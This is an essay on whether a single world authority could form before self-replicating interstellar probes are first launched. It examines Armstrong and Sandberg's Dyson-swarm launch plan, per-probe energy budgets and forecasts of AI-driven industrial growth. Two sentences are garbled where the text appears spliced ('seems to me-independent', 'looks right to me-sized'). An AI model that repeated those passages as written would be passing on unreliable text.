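# Whether a Singleton Can Form Before the First Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes Launch

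## What a singleton is and why the first launch matters

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, which writers on the long-term future use when asking whether humanity will ever be able to act as one. A self-replicating interstellar probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the material there and sends the copies onward. Neither exists yet. If the probes come first, whoever or whatever travels with them may be beyond the reach of any authority that later forms on Earth. Advanced AI could speed up the engineering of probes, and it could also help bring the whole world under one power or one agreement.

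### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the agency at the top of a singleton two main powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency could be, for example, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody else could thwart its plans.

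Bostrom also counts some cases without a ruler as singletons. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same values, the cultures and their shared values would together form an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code might also spread if its followers favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can catch those who break it, even people who don't care for it benefit from joining, so it could become universal.

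A singleton need not be uniform. It could contain enormous numbers of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed. According to Bostrom, every singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately produce a result that none of them wanted, as in an arms race.

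Some people find the idea of a singleton too loose to be useful. In an exchange prompted by *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the post's author argued that "one agent" and "many agents" are mostly two ways of picturing the same system. Even a single human mind coordinates imperfectly with itself. The author preferred to name a specific failure and then ask what coordination would prevent it. That is a fair complaint, and interstellar launches present such a failure, in which somebody sends out a probe that nobody else can stop or control.

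Under Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach of Earth. But several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. A probe that leaves before Earth unifies can therefore prevent a singleton or limit what it controls. While the probe's descendants are near enough to affect Earth and answer to nobody there, Earth's government is not a singleton, however complete its control of the planet. If they get so far away that contact ends, Earth may have a singleton, but it would have no say over most of what humanity has settled.

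Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. This hypothesis has no deadline, but a launch would impose one. Bostrom also doesn't assume that the result would be good. When a state today adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. Nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it in these ways, and good enough surveillance might let it last forever. Whether a singleton can form before the first launch is a question about dates and means. Even a world tyranny formed the year before would count, so answering yes doesn't mean recommending a singleton.

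### Why people want expansion governed

The classic argument is economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson imagines colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, grow there for a while, and then send out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so the first to land keeps what it finds. If colonies at the front of the wave could launch more seeds than they needed for one to survive the trip, some colonists there could leave a little sooner, or fly a little farther, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until the surplus is gone and each oasis yields, on average, one surviving seed. Resources that could have supported other things at the oasis have gone into speed. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

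Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that a race to settle space would use up much of its resources. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can usefully fly, and by Sandberg's calculations the resources needed to approach those limits are very small compared with the volume of space the probes can reach. Sandberg still thinks settlers could waste a great deal if they lose contact before anyone has set decent ground rules, because coordination can't be enforced over large distances. They might fight early, for instance, or use up resources that would be worth far more in the distant future. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries instead about disasters that could wreck a whole galaxy. Nobody knows whether physics allows such disasters, but if it does, the chances add up across independent actors. A one-in-a-million risk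 per star system is close to a certainty across ten million systems.

The worry about enforcement seems to me-independent of the quarrel over waste.

This argument holds whether or not a race would waste much, because it concerns who could still intervene after the settlers have left.

### Two dates

A singleton forms in time if unification comes before the first probe launch. Unification happens when some agency first meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

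Transformative AI is AI able to do most of the work, including research, that now needs people. The interval is the time from its arrival to the first feasible launch of a self-replicating interstellar probe. Its length determines how much time there would be to form a singleton through conquest, treaty, bargaining or slow political integration. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives a possible starting point. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this delay as a recommendation, not a forecast. Superintelligence is a higher bar than transformative AI, so the interval could begin before either year.

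The definition uses the word "feasible" because a launch may be possible for decades before anyone attempts one. A singleton that formed during those decades would still precede the first launch, but only because others had held back, and it would be unwise to rely on that.

The two dates also share causes. A Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun to capture much of its output, could power large-scale launches. It might also give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that such a lead is relative to its time, since what would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. The entry adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from both present and future attacks.

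One reader of *Relativistic Colonization* concluded that people should try to avoid getting powerful space technology before a singleton forms, and so should perhaps hope for a fast AI takeoff (an abrupt rise in AI capability) rather than a slow one. The conclusion about takeoff speed follows only if a fast takeoff brings unification forward by more than it brings the first launch forward, and it might do the opposite.

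### Which launch?

Phil Plait's *NASA has launched five interstellar missions* lists the two Pioneers, the two Voyagers and New Horizons as craft already sent out toward the stars. A private venture, Fermi Explorer, aims to launch another before the end of 2029 for less than $15 million, and to get it at least 99% of the way to Alpha Centauri within 80,000 years. None of these craft can build anything when they arrive, so the launch that matters is the first of a machine that can, because it could found a rival power.

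"The launch" could mean three events. The first launch is the departure of one working self-replicating probe. One is enough in principle, since its copies can make more copies, but it can fail on the way, and people at home may have time to send something faster after it. A mass launch sends probes to very many stars or galaxies at once. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had earlier outlined one that used a small fraction of a solar system's resources to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Undoing a mass launch would require chasing an enormous number of probes in every direction.

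The point of no return is the moment after which no later authority could catch up with those who have left. Hanson's later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, explains how it might come about. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after colonists who left without permission. As growth and innovation slow, the pursuers lose that advantage. Once enough colonists with different enough aims are far enough out and moving fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre can do little to coordinate them. The expansion of the universe sets a harder limit. Sandberg notes that one group can permanently outrun another by settling beyond the farthest distance the other can ever reach.

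The first launch and the point of no return could therefore be far apart, and a singleton that formed too late for the first launch might still form before the point of no return. But under the assumptions of Hanson's 1998 model, colonists who want to stay at the front should not leave the solar system in earnest until growth at home starts to slow. On Hanson's later account, reprisals start to get difficult at roughly the same time, so the mass departure and the loss of control might happen close together.

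Sandberg finds that the group with more resources wins an open race from the same starting point, which gives the weaker group a reason to launch early and in secret. So the first launch may well come from whoever expects to lose on Earth.

A mass launch can also be a tool of control. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider groups in space trying to constrain one another or escape. They expect either a flight at a significant fraction of the speed of light or a mass expansion to claim as many resources as possible, and they note that a group could use mass expansion to preempt an escape. A mass launch could therefore end the prospect of a common authority or extend that authority to other stars, depending a good deal on who carries it out.

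### Launch control without a singleton

An authority could stop unauthorized probes without governing much else. It would need only launch control, the power to decide who may send probes out of the solar system. Any singleton would have this power, since independent colonies within reach would end its supremacy. But rival states could also share launch control while disagreeing about everything else. Launch control might therefore arrive well before unification, and possibly before the first launch even if unification would come too late. However, it has to last, since a ban that lapses after fifty years only delays the launch by fifty years.

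A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book about superintelligence, proposed a similarly narrow idea, that a singleton could exist only to hold back evolutionary competition. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that such a limited singleton would not be very important, and he doubted that the notion had a clear meaning. But he was rejecting the worry about evolution behind the proposal, and someone who worries about weapons or broken agreements could still want launch control.

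Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes requiring every departing probe to carry a superintelligent AI. The AI would keep a decisive strategic advantage in the new colony, enforce a short universal code and let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. The case for this is that punishment after the fact is useless across intergalactic distances, since an aggressor's neighbours may need millions of years just to learn that it has seized a galaxy and prepare a response. The scheme needs only launch control at home, but in the colonies it looks very much like Bostrom's self-enforcing code, with an unchallengeable enforcer in every system. It also carries a singleton's dangers, because a bad code could become permanent and one bug in identical enforcers could expose every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that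 the enforcers would stick to the narrow code.

The fewer resources a launch needs, the harder launches would be to control. If a launch needs a visible share of the Sun's output, few could attempt it, and they couldn't hide it. If a single company could launch probes using the resources of one asteroid, inspectors would have to watch every asteroid.

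## The 2013 plan for launching probes from the solar system

How hard it would be to control launches depends on what a launch requires, which few people have calculated. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that people rarely work out how hard a Dyson sphere would be to build. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) is one exception. It describes how to get from one square kilometre of solar panels to probes bound for every galaxy that humanity could ever reach.

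The 2013 paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens although the universe has had plenty of room and time for them. If a civilization can easily send probes between galaxies, then aliens from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now, which makes their absence harder to explain. It hardly matters to that argument whether the project takes thirty years or thirty thousand, but the difference matters a great deal to whether a singleton can form before the launch, so some of the paper's numbers need closer scrutiny here.

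The method is exploratory engineering, the search for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that any task people can perform can be automated. They expect AI and self-replicating machines at some point in "the next few millennia". Their timetable starts once these technologies exist, so it contains no calendar dates.

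### The replicator and its brakes

The plan separates the replicator, which copies itself at the destination, from the probe, which is everything that leaves the launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tons as the upper limit on the replicator's mass, from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas. The smallest candidate is a proposed molecular assembler weighing about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, which nobody knows how to build. An acorn falls in between. It can weigh as little as a gram, and it is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a big factory for making more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams for the replicator, including the AI and the manipulator arms. Data storage isn't an obstacle, since at the density of DNA a gram holds almost 10²¹ bits.

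The 30-gram figure is a guess, though. In a conference talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong (2018) remarked that many people find the figure ridiculous, but that it isn't clear whether they think it is too high or too low.

A fixed launcher can supply the speed at the start, but nothing at the far end will catch the probe, so it has to carry its own brakes. The plan uses rockets. Rocket fuel has to slow down the fuel that remains as well as the payload, and this makes the mass grow exponentially. Rearranged, the relativistic rocket equation gives

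launch mass ÷ replicator mass = exp[ artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c) ]

where v is the speed to lose, c is the speed of light and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. At low speeds artanh(v/c) is almost the same as v/c, and it grows without limit as v approaches c. The exhaust speed depends on η, the share of the fuel's mass that the reaction turns into energy: u/c = √(2η − η²). For uranium fission η is about 0.0009. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that the rocket achieves 90% of this and that 95% of its mass is fuel, which gives an exhaust at about 4% of the speed of light. Fusion gives 8.4%, and antimatter 57%.

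To slow down from half the speed of light using exhaust that moves at 4% of light speed, the probe must start out about a million times heavier than the replicator. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a 31-ton probe, which the plan rounds up to 35 tons. The other two rocket designs are a 15-ton fusion probe launched at 80% of light speed and a 5-kilogram antimatter probe launched at 99%. For the most distant galaxies, the plan also includes a 1-kilogram probe without a rocket, which is slowed by the expansion of the universe.

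Armstrong and Sandberg concede that the fission rocket is perhaps the least conservative part of the design. If the reaction achieved 50% of the theoretical maximum instead of 90%, the probe would grow from 31 tons to about 3,450 tons. They are more conservative in ignoring magnetic sails, which would brake against a galaxy's magnetic field and need far less fuel. In the 2018 talk, Armstrong added an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, in which the probe carries a gun and fires the payload backwards. The payload then doesn't have to carry its own braking fuel, which avoids the exponential growth in fuel mass.

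Armstrong and Sandberg name dust as the other weak point. They suppose that a probe can survive an impact of about 800 kilojoules, comparable to a grenade explosion. At 99% of light speed, a grain of one and a half billionths of a gram hits that hard. Getting one probe through requires launching exp(dAρ) probes, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section (they assume one square centimetre while it coasts) and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31, and they allow 40. The slower probes need only two each. But the number grows exponentially with the density, so ten times as much dust would turn the 31 into hundreds of trillions, and they acknowledge that even leaving our local group of galaxies would then be problematic.

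Dust is also much thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies. The 2013 paper acknowledges that it may be too thick to launch the whole project directly from the Sun, in which case the probes would have to start from a few staging posts some thousands of light-years outside the Milky Way. This would hardly delay the settlement of the universe, but a handful of probes would have to leave the solar system, arrive and build long before the main launch.

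### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching the probes with lasers or with coilguns, which are long rows of electromagnets that pull a projectile along. They assume that half the energy supplied to the launcher becomes the probe's kinetic energy. To power the launches, they propose a Dyson swarm made from Mercury's material, at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Half of the planet's mass spread over a sphere of that radius comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

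The model of Mercury's dismantling starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. In the model, a third of the sunlight that collectors capture reaches Mercury as useful energy. One tenth of this energy launches rock into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest is used to break chemical bonds and reprocess material, or is wasted. Half of the rock is suitable for making collectors. Processing it and placing the finished collectors in orbit takes five years, after which the orbiting collectors also send energy to the mines.

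On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass is mined in the last four years. Jordan Stone, who rebuilt the model for *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, puts that share at 99%. The last material mined still needs five years of processing, so the whole swarm takes about 36 years to build.

The swarm doubles in much less than the five years it takes to process a load of rock. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun catches about 9,000 watts, of which some 300 go into lifting rock. In a year this lifts about a ton, enough for 135 square metres of new collector. By the time the first load has been processed, each square metre has lifted enough material for nearly 700 more. A full swarm has about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the area of the original panels, so reaching it takes 55 doublings, or one every seven or eight months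 on average.

With growth like this, doubling the starting area or halving the efficiency barely changes the finish date. The plan depends on a self-sustaining cycle in which collectors power mines that supply material for more collectors. Armstrong called this "the main assumption" in the 2018 talk. If the cycle works, even an inefficient version takes the planet apart in decades. Armstrong also guessed that the whole world, if it wanted to, could have the first square kilometre in place in 15 years, and that a real project would probably use large asteroids and finish faster than the model. Stone agrees about the asteroids and thinks five years of processing is far too slow for industry run by advanced AI.

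Heat is a serious problem for the model, however. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* notes that near the end, a significant fraction of the Sun's output would be going into one small planet. If all of it turned to heat there, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K, and Mercury's iron and silicates melt at around 2,000 K. The miners would reach their heat limit about two decades in, and could then add energy only as fast as the surface could radiate it. The job would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years, depending on the temperature they could tolerate.

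That objection looks right to me-sized collectors of iron and a single planet, but it bites less on other designs.

The objection holds for heavy iron collectors that all come from one planet, but asteroids are spread out and can cool separately, and thinner collectors would need less material. Centauri Dreams' *Stability of Interstellar Big Dumb Objects* (2026) describes one thin type, the statite, a reflector so light that the pressure of sunlight holds it up against the Sun's gravity, so it doesn't need to orbit. A swarm within decades therefore remains possible, but the 31-year figure shouldn't be relied on heavily.

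### What the six hours are

The "six hours" of the title is how long a finished swarm would have to run to power the most energy-intensive version of the launch. It does not include construction or travel time.

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm delivers a third of that and the launcher passes on half, which leaves about 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts to accelerate the probes. At 80% of light speed, fusion probes could reach 762 million galaxies, and sending two to each would take 1.52 billion probes. Each probe needs 8.99 × 10²⁰ joules, so all of them need 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, which the launcher could deliver in 21,600 seconds, or six hours. The fission version takes half an hour, because slower probes can reach only 116 million galaxies. These times are energy budgets, and nobody would really launch the fusion probes in six hours, since that would mean firing 70,000 fifteen-ton probes every second.

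The preprint's summary table lists the kinetic energy of the 1-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is ten times too high. Kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², and γ is 7.09 at that speed, so the correct value is 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules. The total energy and launch time in the same table are based on the correct value, so nothing else changes.

Replacing the 30-gram replicator with the 500-ton one multiplies the energy and time needed for launch by nearly 17 million. The six hours become 11,400 years, and the fission version takes 938 years. Armstrong and Sandberg correctly call these times insignificant on a cosmic scale, but the difference between six hours and 11,400 years matters a great deal to anyone hoping to form a world government before the launch.

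### The energy for one probe

The plan is for a mass launch and doesn't give the requirements for the first launch, but most of them can be calculated from its equations. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules). The table below divides the kinetic energy of a single probe by that amount. Launcher losses would double every figure in the energy columns.

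| Replicator | Brakes | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Kinetic energy | Equivalent world energy supply | Flight to Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g | Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J | 10 months | 9 years |
| 30 g | Fusion | 50% | 20 kg | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ J | 4 hours | 9 years |
| 30 g | Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J | 18 months | 5.5 years |
| 500 tons | Fission | 50% | 580 million tons | 8.1 × 10²⁷ J | 13.5 million years | 9 years |
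| 500 tons | Fission | 10% | 6,300 tons | 2.8 × 10²¹ J | 5 years | 44 years |
| 500 tons | Fission | 5% | 1,800 tons | 2.0 × 10²⁰ J | 4 months | 87 years |
| 500 tons | Fission | 1% | 640 tons | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ J | 2 days | 437 years |

If engineers can make a 30-gram replicator, energy is hardly an obstacle. With fusion brakes, launching at half the speed of light takes about four hours of the world's energy supply. If the replicator weighs 500 tons, the same speed takes more than thirteen million years of that supply, or about two minutes of a complete swarm's output. Launching a heavy replicator soon therefore requires at least a small part of a swarm.

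Slower probes need much less energy. At 5% of light speed, a probe moves only a little faster than its own exhaust, so the fuel for braking multiplies its launch mass by 3.5, compared with a million at half light speed. The 500-ton replicator then needs about 2 × 10²⁰ joules, less than the 30-gram one needs at half light speed with the same kind of brakes, and reaches Alpha Centauri in 87 years. Even 1% of light speed could be reasonable. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) takes that speed as its starting point for exploring the galaxy, and suggests that idealistic individuals or groups might pay for a few probes.

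Traveling more slowly also reduces both weaknesses that Armstrong and Sandberg identify. A fission rocket at 50% efficiency makes the 5% probe about 1.5 times as heavy, compared with a hundred times for the faster probe. A grain of dust must be nearly 5,000 times heavier to do the same damage at 5% of light speed as at 99%, although a big probe will hit more grains.

A launcher in space could collect its own energy instead of needing a third of the world's annual energy, which nobody is going to provide. Including launcher losses, the slow 500-ton launch takes 4 × 10²⁰ joules. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, about 4,200 square kilometres of collectors, a square 65 kilometres on a side, would gather that in a year. In the Mercury model, the collectors pass this size in roughly the eleventh year, while the complete swarm takes 36 years. At that size, they would add less than a ten-thousandth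 of the energy Mercury already gets from sunlight, so they would avoid the heat problem that threatens the later stages.

The launcher may be harder to obtain than the energy. Armstrong and Sandberg say they haven't described it in much technical detail. To reach half the speed of light on a track as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, a probe would have to withstand about 9,500 times Earth's gravity. At 5% of the speed of light, this drops to 77 times, but someone would still have to build the track, or lasers that can do the same work.

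A slow probe could do without a launcher. If it uses the same fission rocket both to speed up and to brake, it weighs 3.5 × 3.5 times as much as the replicator at departure, or about 6,200 tons. No rocket today comes near the exhaust speed this requires. Freitas's 1980 design allows a mass ratio of about 100 to 1 for each change of speed by 12% of light speed. Scaling that down to changes of 5% gives a departure mass of about 23,000 tons, which is heavy but far below the scale of a planet.

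A first launch could therefore come long before a mass launch, possibly by decades, and be less conspicuous than a swarm. A singleton that forms during the mass launch could be too late to prevent the first launch. But a faster probe might overtake the first one, and only a mass launch could put what Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes" everywhere.

### A replicator that works unattended

The plan assumes a machine that can land on an unfamiliar body and, without help, build everything it is made of. Nobody has built such a machine. The abstract by Armstrong and Sandberg lists "improved automation" among the plan's assumptions, which understates the requirement.

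The most detailed early design is still the one in Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). It adapts Daedalus, a British study of a fusion-powered craft that would fly past a nearby star. Freitas's probe has to stop at the star, which raises the fueled mass from 54,500 tons to 10.7 million tons, for a payload of 1,000 tons. It travels at 12% of light speed. On arrival it lowers a 443-ton "seed" onto a small moon of a giant planet. The seed carries nine kinds of robot, among them miners, chemists, metallurgists and assemblers, and grows over 500 years into a 346,000-ton factory with thirteen kinds of robot. The factory then spends another 500 years building one new probe, while balloon-borne plants in the planet's atmosphere collect ten million tons of fusion fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg give the replication time as 500 years, but that covers only the building of the new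 probe, and a full generation takes about 1,000 years.

Freitas offered this as a demonstration of plausibility, not a blueprint. The same year, a NASA summer study worked on a self-replicating factory for the Moon, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Armstrong and Sandberg rely on this study when they say that future generations should be able to do better than NASA did in 1980.

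*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) starts smaller, with a probe of under 100 kilograms that uses current and near-term technology. The probe would 3D-print only about 70% of each copy's mass from asteroid material. It would carry microchips and other electronics from Earth, because the machines that could make them are too heavy and complicated to copy. Operators on Earth would still handle some of the navigation. Borgue and Hein thought the main limit was AI, which could not then run a large operation of mines and factories. AI has improved a lot since, so making the remaining 30% in space may now be harder than automating the work.

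The parts a machine can't copy matter more for a probe than their percentage suggests. Near Earth, a machine that copies 70% of itself is very useful, because a cargo ship can bring the chips. At another star, it can make copies only until its stock of chips runs out. If its designers overlooked something, a probe at Alpha Centauri would wait almost nine years for an answer from Earth. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), the AI on board would also have to adapt the probe's design to whatever materials it finds in the new system.

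This weakens the case that the first launch must come early. A Dyson swarm is mostly foil and mirrors, and its builders could keep shipping in the difficult parts for years, but a probe can't launch until its replicator is complete. Quite possibly, a large part of a swarm would be running before anybody had a probe worth sending, even though the energy to send it had been available for a decade or two.

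Alex Ellery, an engineer who has worked on the problem for years, is more hopeful, as the title of *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) suggests. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery proposes developing the replicator on the Moon, as an industry that recycles its chemicals and uses common rock-forming minerals. The machine has to be simple enough to make all its own parts, and even then it needs some material from asteroids to complete the cycle. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls full replication a "strong and dangerous requirement" and allows for less capable interstellar probes without it, which could do reconnaissance or carry archives and seed payloads. These would complicate launch control, because an inspector might struggle to tell one kind of probe from another at a distance.

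Engineers also disagree about whether replicators would keep working. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, responds to papers claiming that such machines must fail after a certain number of generations. Such failures would threaten Armstrong and Sandberg's plan less than most, since it reaches nearly every star in two or three generations.

The machines' replication rate is at least as uncertain as their ability to replicate. Freitas's seed grows by 1.3% a year, so it doubles about every 52 years, while the collectors in the Mercury model double every seven or eight months. At Freitas's rate, the 55 doublings from a square kilometre to a full swarm would take nearly 2,900 years.

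## How far AI could shorten the time to a first launch

Some people who study the effects of AI expect machines to multiply even faster than in the Mercury plan, and expect AI to shorten the research that has to come first. A rough estimate of the interval adds the two together:

interval ≈ research time + (number of doublings × doubling time)

Research time is how long it takes to invent a working replicator, its brakes and a way to launch it. The number of times industry must double depends on how much industry a launch needs and how much exists at the start. Factories can multiply while engineers are still designing the probe, and if they do, adding research time to the time industry takes to grow overestimates the interval. If the two overlap completely, the interval is only as long as the longer one.

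### Counting the doublings

In the comments on Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a reader gave the worked example of a space colony with 10⁹ kilograms of machinery, or a million tons. The colony would have to double about 48 times to match Mercury's mass of about 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. That would take 48 years at one doubling a year, four years at one a month, and less than a year at one a week.

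A first launch needs far fewer doublings. The 4,200 square kilometres of collectors that could launch a slow 500-ton replicator would weigh about 16 million tons, even if they were as heavy per square metre as those in the Mercury plan. If the mines, factories and launcher weigh a hundred times as much as the collectors, the colony needs about eleven doublings, which would take eleven years, months or weeks at the same three rates.

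The starting mass matters more for a launch than for a swarm. If the colony begins with a thousand tons instead of a million, both tasks need ten more doublings. This nearly doubles the number needed for a first launch, from 11 to 21, but adds only about a fifth to the number needed for a swarm, from 48 to 58.

### How fast machines could multiply

In an industrial explosion, growth in physical production accelerates rapidly. This could begin once machines can build more machines without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the explosion into three stages.

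At first robots are scarce, so AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, which is only a little over three doublings. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and another twofold gain as people leave desk jobs for manual ones. Their evidence is that the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Some of those firms probably owe their lead to things others can't copy, so tenfold may be too high.

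The next stage is factories that run without people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it, the stock of robots would double in about a year. The world's stock last took six years to double. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its own physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and they think superhuman management could cut that by a factor of two to four. A second method, which they trust less, starts from how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months, but the need to build new factories brings the estimate back to about a year.

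The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things at the atomic scale and might double in number within days or weeks. The evidence for this speed comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that matter can copy itself quickly, but they don't manufacture complex machinery such as rocket engines, and they eat food that other organisms have already produced.

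Doubling times may also shrink, because industries learn to produce more cheaply as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on past learning curves, that the stock of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If machinery starts at one doubling a year, the doubling time halves after every five doublings, and it never falls below a month, the 48 doublings take about 12 years instead of 48. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, they take about five and a half years. But the learning curves come from industries on Earth, and nobody knows whether they would hold while production grows by a factor of hundreds of trillions.

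Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates annual doubling from more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow to the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. When Binder replaces human workers with robots and chips in the calculation, output doubles roughly every year using the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference. An economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months, and one that gives up fossil fuels takes closer to two years than one.

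These figures apply to an economy that already has the right mix of machines. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and few robots, so Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the EA Forum thought the work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables don't cover whether AI will learn every job in 402 industries or whether governments will let it do them. Binder responds to worries about the last few jobs by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That might be enough on Earth, but few people would be in space to do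 the remaining work, and twentyfold growth is only a little over four of the eleven doublings needed for a first launch.

### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Binder has also asked how fast an economy could grow with better technology, starting with energy. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* describes a solar panel that is little more than a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. It would last only a year, but a fleet that doubles every few weeks or months doesn't need panels that last 25 years.

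The limit on growth comes from the energy payback time, the time a system takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. With a thousand kilometres of transmission lines and batteries for the night, Binder gets 10.4 days. Factories also take energy to build, and fast growth makes this more expensive, since a new factory has had little time to spread its cost over what it makes. If λ is the growth rate per day, the fastest possible growth satisfies

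10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

where 10.4λ accounts for the energy that goes directly into the power system and 154λ² for the energy that goes into the factories. The solution is λ ≈ 0.054, a doubling every 13 days. Construction and supply delays raise this to 16. Across several designs, and with up to twelve days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

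Binder says this bound covers only energy. In the same series' model of current industry, making energy free would cut the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would limit growth. Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much but is less sure about robots and chips, which have long supply chains. A whole economy that doubles in weeks is therefore still speculation.

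It would also soon run out of room on Earth. By Binder's figures, covering all the land with these panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Reaching the Sun's full output from today's energy use takes 44 doublings, so about 36 would have to happen in space. Panels there would need no batteries for the night, but they would need a different design, and their makers would have no ready supply of plastics or of the air that Binder's batteries use.

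### Heat, materials and transport

The simple sum leaves out obstacles to growth, such as heat. Faster doubling would only bring miners on Mercury to their heat limit sooner.

Rare materials can also interrupt growth. Binder's panels would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, and tin would run short at around 1,000. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater and perhaps design panels without caesium. Stone suspects that the bottleneck in space would be something needed in small amounts, such as a rare material for onboard computers or argon for ion thrusters.

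Transport is a bigger problem for the fastest forecasts. If cargo takes three months to travel between asteroids, a colony that doubles every week grows about 8,000-fold before the cargo arrives, so it would need roughly 8,000 tons in transit for every ton already at work. A colony that doubles once a year would need about a fifth of a ton. Weekly doubling is therefore plausible only if almost all the material comes from nearby. A single large asteroid might supply enough for a first launch, but a swarm built from asteroids scattered around the Sun probably couldn't grow that fast.

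### How long the research might take

The number of doublings can be calculated, but the research time is mostly guesswork, as Epoch AI pointed out in a July 2026 essay. Epoch AI accepts that AI research might accelerate sharply once AI does all of it, but doubts that a huge supply of excellent AI workers would lead to finished technologies a couple of years later.

Epoch AI wants people to estimate how long particular technologies would take to develop, and its first example is the self-replicating interstellar probe. It suggests defining the probe precisely, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would need. One could assume, for instance, that each AI can replace any remote worker and runs on a single high-end chip. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such work, Binder's on solar power. The probe Epoch AI proposes studying travels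 at a large fraction of the speed of light. A slower probe might be ready much earlier, so a study of the fast one could overestimate the time to a first launch.

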